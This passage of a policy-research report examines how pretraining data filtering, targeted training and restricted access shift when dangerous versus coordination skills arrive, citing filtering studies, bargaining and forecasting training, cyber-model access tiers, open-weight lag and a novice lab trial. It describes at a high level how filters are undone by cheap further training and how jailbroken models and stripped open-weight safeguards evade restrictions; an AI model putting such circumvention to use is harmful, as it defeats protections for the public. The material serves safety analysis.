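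Later models may achieve part of the gain without scaffolds, as reasoning models did without step-by-step prompting. In a test on 90 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast's advantage was especially large when GPT-5.4 used little reasoning, so longer reasoning seems to replace some of the structure. Prompts that a team spends a year refining may therefore be unnecessary for the next model.

Retrieval and pooling answers should stay useful longer. Training can't teach a model about events that happen afterwards, so it will always need a source of current news. Pooling will keep working as long as different companies' models make different mistakes.

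## Training data as a way to raise or withhold a skill

Training data shapes a model's weights, which a scaffold leaves unchanged. Developers can leave out documents that teach a dangerous skill or add examples that teach a useful one.

Developers can withhold a skill more reliably by leaving out training data if the skill rests on knowledge rather than reasoning. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which side effects turned up in a particular drug trial, so leaving out every report of the trial keeps the model from learning them. But a model that has never seen a proof of some theorem may still find one using methods it learned from other mathematics, so leaving out the proof may only make the task harder.

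O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering training data works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small share of the documents. They doubt that it works for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Earlier experiments that removed toxic text from the training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate.

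Most dangerous skills combine facts with reasoning, and better reasoning can replace some of the facts. A stronger model may infer from textbook biology what a weaker one would need in its training data. If that happens often, filtering training data should become less effective as models grow. Researchers can test this by removing the same data from the training sets of models of different sizes.

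### How developers screen documents

Filtering takes place before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats in four steps:

1. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous topics in biology, which gave them a list of warning terms.
2. They searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two went straight into the training set, which dealt with more than 90% of the collection.
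3. A classifier, here a small language model trained to sort text into categories, judged the rest. It had learned from 198,184 examples that included ordinary biology, so that it could let harmless textbooks through.
4. They removed the documents that the classifier rated as hazardous and filled the space with other text, so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount.

The list had about 6,000 terms and the collection more than 400 million documents, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project. Screening added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, mainly because the word search takes so little computation.

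### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. Their strict filter removed every document with two or more warning terms, without using the classifier. That was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of documents there.

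They tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, so a high score is weak evidence of knowledge. They therefore made two harder versions. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and the filtered models did worse on it than the unfiltered model. In the second, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The gap was larger on this version, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

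General scores hardly changed. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found a smaller effect at Anthropic. They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data, and the model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance score (2.9 of 8.7 points). Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. Stricter cut-offs removed more hazardous knowledge, but they also removed harmless knowledge, mainly of ordinary chemistry and biology.

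Chen and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier does not always make a better filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate of their classifiers on test documents, but adding it as a second check slightly raised the trained model's hazardous score. The test documents were synthetic and probably differ from real web pages in important ways.

### How the effect changes with model size

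The 2026 studies cover wider ranges of model size, although none of their models is larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They wanted to remove medical skill while keeping skill in biology, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

Filtering whole documents is a crude way to withhold a skill, because a model can learn from fragments inside documents that look harmless. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from the few French phrases scattered through its English training text. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled individual tokens, then either kept the model from learning from the medical ones or replaced them with blanks.

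At the largest size, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the blanked-out model with 1/7,000 of the training computation, and as well as the document-filtered model with 1/30. Both gaps widened with model size. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

Filtered models could also still be trained to refuse questions about the filtered subject, although some researchers had worried that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained on text with blanks refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and answered ordinary ones as before. The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

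Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widen from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They also tested an alternative that keeps the knowledge in a removable part of the model:

1. Add a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject.
2. Train the whole model on general text as usual.
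3. When the text is about virology, for example, always update the virology neurons but update the general weights only some of the time.
4. After training, delete the virology neurons or leave them in.

Deleting a group removed about as much knowledge as filtering did. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 versions of the model, while filtering would need a separate run for each. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, says the company has not used the method in any production model.

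### Biological models trained without viruses

Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which further training gave the model a modest ability with these viruses. The study could not show how much the exclusion had achieved, because nobody has trained a version of Evo 2 without it for comparison.

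Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with smaller models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the team compared the predictions with laboratory measurements.

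| Training data | Gain on viral proteins from smallest to largest model | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.196 | 0.23 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.23 |

Improvement here means a higher rank correlation with the measurements. Filtering removed nearly two thirds of the improvement on viral proteins and none of it elsewhere. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the effect at the largest model size came from a single family, the retroviruses, and the team trained each model only once.

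When the filter removed only some viral families, the models got worse mostly on those families. Skill in this field seems to depend on having seen the particular proteins, and filtering is best suited to removing that kind of knowledge.

These results are evidence against the idea that larger models can work out what a filter removed. But the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster, and the filtered ones improved too. A filtered model that keeps improving can still cross a dangerous threshold, only later. The language models in these experiments were also too small to reason well about unfamiliar problems, and the studies mostly measured how well they predict text. No one has tested whether a leading model could reconstruct withheld biology from the rest of its training data.

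### How long the ignorance lasts

Later training or supplied documents can restore withheld knowledge, so filters differ mainly in how difficult they make this. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. Most earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, so a company that adapts a filtered model to its own business is unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

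Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be a bigger obstacle than computation. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are deliberately less sensitive than the hazardous information they stand in for. The difficulty of obtaining data offers less protection where the data are already public, as most protein sequences are. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that less than $80 of computing time would undo the filter even in their largest model.

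Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering harder to undo by also using the documents it removes. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained their model for one step to get worse at predicting removed medical text. The table shows how much further training it took to undo each method, relative to document filtering alone. Unlearning means training a finished model to lose a skill.

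| Parameters | Unlearning after pretraining | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 20.4 times |

The advantage of suppression grows quickly with model size, but it is still small in absolute terms. Twenty times as much further training is about 2 million tokens, compared with roughly 20 billion in pretraining. Suppression also left the largest model somewhat worse at biology than filtering alone did. If the ratio kept growing at this pace, suppression could become a serious obstacle in much larger models, but that forecast rests on only four model sizes, all smaller than any leading model.

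### Skills that grow out of ordinary ones

Filtering training data is most useful for withholding a skill that depends on facts few documents contain. It is much less useful for cyberattack, because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding what the code does, and developers want models that understand code. Removing published accounts of attacks would take away known tricks but leave that understanding in place. The model could then relearn many of the tricks through reinforcement learning, which suits cyber skills well.

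The only direct evidence comes from Roland and colleagues, whose four subjects included cybersecurity. Removing cybersecurity worked about as well as filtering. But their cybersecurity data were research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted the next token of such papers. The model still learned from a large general collection of code, so it might predict a security paper badly and still find the bug the paper describes.

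Anthropic acknowledges that the experiments did not test performance on real tasks, and that some skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Rathi and Radford raise a related difficulty. Their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, as a stand-in for text that improves medical skill, but some documents build a skill without mentioning the subject. For cyberattack, these would include many ordinary programming guides.

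Part of cyber skill seems to be specific to cyber, since GLM-5.2 was further along in cyber than in software engineering. If that part comes from practice on security exercises, a developer could withhold it by leaving the exercises out of reinforcement learning. This might limit the skill more than removing documents would, but it would not affect the part that comes with better programming, and it would deprive defenders of the skill too.

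Weapons-relevant biology falls somewhere in between. Much of it consists of specific findings, but it depends on the same laboratory methods and biological principles that medical researchers need. The losses Chen and colleagues saw in ordinary biology at stricter cut-offs are an early sign of this overlap.

### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues tried to teach bargaining to two small open-weight models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 (*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026). In the task, a buyer and a seller haggle over the price of one item, and each has a private limit. If the seller needs at least $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, there is $40 to divide, and a price of $90 gives the seller 75% of it. In some scenarios the limits don't overlap, and the right result is no deal.

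The Qwen models were trained in two stages. First, they learned to imitate the moves of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, as it bargained against itself. Then they bargained against GPT-4.1 and learned through reinforcement learning. They tried each scenario eight times, and training favoured the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

Imitation greatly increased the share of the gains that the models won. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

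| Role and opponent | Untrained | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer against GPT-4.1 | 22% | 41% |
| Buyer against o3-mini | 11% | 36% |
| Seller against GPT-4.1 | 33% | 61% |
| Seller against o3-mini | 25% | 65% |

The skill carried over to new situations. Neither stage of training included o3-mini as an opponent. The improvement was also largest on cheap items, where there is little room for error. When the small model was buying from o3-mini in the cheapest fifth of cases, its share of the gains rose from 2% to 32%. It had apparently learned to scale its offers to the value of the item. But the tests only covered prices of consumer goods, so they don't show that the skill would carry over to negotiations with several issues or with people.

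The shares in the table count only completed deals. The small model also closed more deals as a buyer against GPT-4.1 after imitation (70%, up from 54%). Its share of all available gains, counting failed negotiations as zero, therefore rose from 12% to 28%. In a tournament among five larger models, buyers scored between 21% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 46% (o3) on the same measure, and GPT-4.1 scored 32%. The comparison is rough because the opponents differed, but training brought the small model into the range of much larger ones.

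This is a clear example of a targeted boost, because the trained and untrained models share the same size and pretraining. Part of it may have come from learning to negotiate coherently at all, since the untrained model was such a weak buyer. Bergemann and colleagues measured only negotiation, so their results can't show whether other skills also improved.

The larger model did worse as a seller. After imitation, it closed only 49% of possible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97%. Its share of the gains from the deals it closed rose, but to no more than 68% in any price range, so its overall share was at most 0.49 × 68%, or about 33%, compared with 38% before training. Imitation had taught it to hold out for good terms to the point that it earned less overall. Its bargaining also got worse as a coordination skill, because about half of the deals that would have helped both sides never happened.

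Reinforcement learning then undid both changes. As a seller, the larger model again closed 99% of deals, and its share returned to 40%. On most measures, the models ended within two percentage points of where they had started. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. The outcome reward was zero whether a model sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, so training gave it little reason to refuse a bad deal. They propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond a model's limit.

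The reward also depended only on a model's own share. A developer who wanted to train a mediator would have to reward the total gains of both sides and use negotiations with several issues.

### Learning from resolved forecasts

Forecasting has a more reliable reward. A model gets its best expected Brier score by giving honest probabilities, so forecasting has no equivalent of the walk-away problem. Training also needs no human judge.

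The difficulty is that scores on individual forecasts are noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecast is 70% while another is 60%. If the event happens, the 70% forecast scores 0.07 better. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores 0.13 worse. On average it scores only 0.01 better, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so it takes more than 300 such questions before the average difference is twice its standard error. A bargaining simulator can produce unlimited new scenarios, but only a limited number of real-world forecasting questions resolve each month, and old ones are useless if the model has already read the answers.

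The forecasting pipeline that Halawi and colleagues built gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Fine-tuning put GPT-3.5 slightly ahead of an unmodified GPT-4, so it made up for a whole generation of general progress. Fine-tuning improved GPT-4 by only about 2%, or about two weeks of progress at the 4% a month used earlier for scaffolds.

The best combination of models that Aitchison and colleagues found included a fine-tuned open-weight model, which suggests that a trained open model can be useful alongside the leading commercial ones. Its inclusion doesn't show how much the training added, because the other models differ from it in many ways besides forecasting practice.

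### Withholding and raising compared

| | Withholding by filtering | Raising by further training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | From a third of measured hazardous knowledge to nearly all of it, depending on the filter and the test | Large for weak models, small or negative for some stronger ones |
| Cost | Under 1% of training computation, plus some loss in neighbouring subjects | For the bargaining models, one machine with eight graphics processors |
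| Durability | Lasts until somebody restores the knowledge | Lasts until later training disturbs it or a better general model overtakes it |
| Who can do it | The original developer, before pretraining | Anyone with an open-weight model and suitable data |

The loss of training data may be a bigger drawback of filtering than the computation needed for screening. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters for quality, not for danger, and found that with enough computation it is best not to filter, because large models benefit even from poor text. Companies that are running short of data will therefore be reluctant to discard 8% of it. A narrow filter discards less, but it also leaves more text from which the model can piece together what was removed.

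A skill withheld by filtering training data has to stay out of reach of people who want to restore it, whereas an added skill, such as treaty advice, only has to survive the owner's next update, because nobody has a reason to remove it. A developer can make filtering more durable by keeping the model's weights private, since this can stop most people from retraining it, but users can still supply their own documents.

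In the lead-time formula, a filter acts as a negative boost to the dangerous skill. No study has measured the size of this effect in ECI points. It could be larger than average test scores suggest if the filter removes one essential fact that the model can't infer. But a filter that greatly lowers scores may not delay the skill at all if it leaves in the knowledge the task requires.

Raising a skill also requires fewer people to cooperate than withholding one. One funder can pay to train a better forecaster and publish the weights. Filtering delays a dangerous skill only if every developer near the frontier does it, including those that release open weights. Each has to decide before a training run begins, because a developer that discovers a dangerous skill in a finished model would have to pay for pretraining again to filter the data.

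## Access to models, laboratories and private information

A developer who finds a dangerous skill in a finished model can still limit who uses the model. People with access may lack the laboratory, materials or training to act on its answers. Helpful skills can be delayed too, since a model that gives good advice on treaties changes nothing until governments trust it with their secrets and act on its advice. These delays can matter as much as the order in which models acquire the skills.

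### Who received the strongest models first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model publicly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received the model first. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

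In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Starting with large software makers makes sense, because one fix to a web browser protects everyone who installs the update. But a water company that runs its own old software had to wait two months longer to examine it. In October Anthropic moved to three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

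OpenAI also uses levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes them as they stood in May.

| Version | Intended use | Users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General work, with standard safeguards | Everyone |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking fixes | Verified defenders |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised test attacks | Defenders of critical infrastructure, after stricter checks |

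OpenAI's examples show how much permission matters. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack on a published flaw, while the trusted-access version wrote one. When the request was to run the attack on a live target, the trusted-access version offered defensive checks instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into a test service. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A capability index would therefore not capture most of the difference between these versions.

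These programmes are large. In April, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that OpenAI was extending trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

OpenAI took a similar approach in biology with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research. Its first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that only American organisations could apply at first. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in secure systems. But anyone can use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's standard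 models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind*.

Many specialised biological tools have no such restrictions. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

### How long restricted access lasts

Restricting access to Mythos Preview began to offer less protection within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported on 7 May that GPT-5.5, already on general release, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's safeguards still limited what the public could do with GPT-5.5, so how long attackers would be delayed now depended on two companies.

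An open-weight model removes that dependence. Users can strip out its safeguards (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The time an open-weight model takes to catch up with a restricted one is therefore a rough estimate of how long restricting access can delay attackers.

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index. Public tests may make open models' lag look shorter than it is. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

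A lag of 4 to 7 months from 7 April would put the arrival of an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026, and a lag of 8 to 10 months would put it between early December and early February 2027. Epoch AI's October estimate places GLM-5.3 near the level of the best closed models around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up.

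A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, in general capability since January 2026. If the leading models improved by 14 points a year, the same 8-point gap would be a lag of nearly seven months.

Defenders can't use the whole delay. Organisations that joined in June had about two months less than the first partners, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools, while about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview in June.

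### Falling costs and cheap attacks

Price is also a barrier, but Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year on average. It falls 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt at a simulated network attack, which would cost at least $2,500 at those prices. If costs fell at the early rate of 66% a quarter, that minimum would fall to about $290 after six months. At the average rate, it would fall to about $700.

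These figures are only a guide to the cost of a cyberattack. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases its estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. A real attack also involves failed attempts and human supervision, whose costs may fall more slowly. A lower price doesn't help criminals if the company refuses to serve them. It matters most once an open-weight model has the skill, because more people can then afford to run it without a company's oversight.

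Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that company guardrails will fail in the long term because small open models can run on a personal computer. Doctors know how to poison people, but their long training also teaches them ethics. These models could give the same knowledge to people without that training.

Attackers already have other ways around the restrictions. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell custom models, AI hacking services and "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards no longer work.

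In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a report on attacks by AI agents. According to Martin's summary, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), these attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of the hacking programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission.

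The timing fits the estimated lag, but the NCSC's findings don't show that attackers had reached the level of Mythos Preview. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents were faster and more persistent than people, and cheap to run in large numbers. Much cybercrime evidently needs less skill than the restricted models have, so restricting the best model does little to stop it.

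The restrictions may still have helped with newly discovered flaws. Earlier in November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. We would expect this gap between discovery and exploitation if defenders found the flaws first, although some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

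### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, someone with unrestricted access to a model still has to do the physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with this work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

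Participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks used a type of virus common in gene therapy to model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

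| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. AI users also finished growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had completed the core tasks.

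The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. That fits the idea that people learn some laboratory skills better by watching than by reading.

The trial can't rule out a large effect on the core tasks. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, both higher than the actual rates. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters also guessed too high, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

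The real work would also be harder than the study, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But they used models from mid-2025 and had only four hours of AI training. Newer models, specialised tools or more practice could make AI more useful.

Beginners gain more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. The leading model scored 43.8% on its own, which suggests that novices may not be getting all the help a model can offer.

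Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such studies directly, since the studies test different kinds of work. They also cite two earlier experiments, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, that found no significant benefit from AI even for written answers or attack plans. The large gain in the newer study suggests that AI has become more helpful with digital work, and it could later become more helpful in the laboratory too.

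### How physical barriers could weaken

Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for hands-on skill provides. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which argues that this barrier is overstated because current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. Beginners may still fail to complete the experiment with accurate guidance, and only a new trial could show how many would succeed.

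Robots may also replace some of the manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot assembled DNA correctly using scripts written by o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. Another system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. If commercial laboratories offer such robots to remote customers, their checks on customers will matter more than the customers' manual skill.

Materials are easier to control than knowledge. A design on a computer has to become physical DNA before anyone can use it, so companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. However, much of this screening looks for similarity to known hazards, so it can miss AI-designed sequences that work similarly but look different. People could also bypass these checks by making DNA on small machines in their own laboratories. Physical barriers slow lone beginners most, because organised groups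 can pool skills and equipment, and insiders already have access.

Cyberattacks have no such physical step. A failed attempt may take an agent seconds, whereas a failed cell culture can waste days and materials. Once an attack program works, copying it costs almost nothing. The main obstacle is the target's defences. The AISI tests largely leave these out, because the attacker starts inside an undefended simulated network. The NCSC found that current attack programs are easy to detect, although future ones may be harder to spot.

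### Confidential aims, secret data and legal authority

Coordination tools need information that people have good reasons to hide. A negotiator who reveals the worst deal she would accept will probably get that deal. Forethought suggests using AI systems that process each side's private information and reveal only the agreement they find. AI arms inspectors could similarly check a weapons site without revealing the site's other secrets.

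Confidentiality alone doesn't make people honest. Suppose a tool asks a buyer and a seller for their limits in private and sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer would pay $100 and the seller needs $60, the price is $80. A buyer who claims a limit of $70 pays only $65. Both sides therefore have a reason to misstate their limits, and sometimes they do so by so much that they miss a deal both would have accepted.

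If the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and both sides exaggerate by the amount that serves them best, they reach a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. About 44% of the deals that would benefit both sides fail, which wastes 16% of the possible gains. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no pricing rule can do better in this case without an outside subsidy. Better reasoning can't prevent these losses, but a trusted system that checked each side's claims against that side's internal documents might.

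Secrecy also restricts forecasting. The best public forecasting bots rely on news and open records, but a government may want forecasts based on classified intelligence. A bot that uses such intelligence has to run on secure government computers. The government may also be unable to share the evidence with a rival, who has little reason to believe the forecast without seeing it.

However good the advice is, only officials with legal authority can make an agreement. An American president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present support it. AI could draft the text in minutes, but that would not speed up the vote.

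Anthropic's experimental market avoided most of these problems because one company ran it and employed all the participants. Even so, people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice their disadvantage, so governments have reason to be cautious. Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy, but not whether a ministry would act on an unwelcome forecast.

### The last party to adopt

An attacker needs nobody else's agreement, but a negotiation tool helps only when every essential party accepts it. Suppose six organisations take six months on average to adopt a new AI tool, each with the same chance of adopting every month. The first of the six adopts after one month on average. The last takes

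6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 14.7 months.

Attacks begin after a month if the six are criminal groups, but if they are governments that all have to use the same tool, they wait more than a year.

These delays can be longer than the time between the two skills appearing in models. In the earlier example, a 10-point boost made the coordination skill appear 2.6 months before the dangerous one. If restricted access then delays attackers by five months, they can use the dangerous skill 7.6 months after the coordination skill appears. Six governments that need 14.7 months from that same starting point would be about seven months too late.

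Halving the average adoption time to three months would cut the governments' wait to 7.4 months, just in time. At 14 ECI points a year, this would save as much time as a further targeted boost of about 9 points, and faster adoption doesn't require any change to the model.

| Barrier | What it mainly delays | What policy can change |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to models | Advanced cyberattack, probably by months | Which defenders get access first, and how fast they fix flaws |
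| Laboratory skill and materials | Biological attacks, especially by beginners | DNA screening and checks on customers of automated laboratories |
| Confidential or classified information | Negotiation and government forecasting | Secure computers and independent checks of privacy |
| Legal authority | Agreements | Advance approval for trials and limited commitments |
| Trust between parties | Shared tools | Joint testing and a public record of results |

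Policy can do least about the incentive to exaggerate and the number of parties that must consent to an agreement. Preparation is more promising. Governments could test a forecaster on old classified questions, or practise with a negotiation tool on a minor trade dispute, before they need either in a crisis.

Publishing a model's weights lets attackers use its capabilities sooner, but it also lets rival governments inspect the same model and run it on their own computers. Users can lose access to a closed model at short notice. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign ministry would hesitate to rely on a model for treaty advice if another government could cut off access to it. If such advice requires less general capability than advanced cyberattacks, an older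 or smaller open model could serve both sides without giving attackers much they don't already have.
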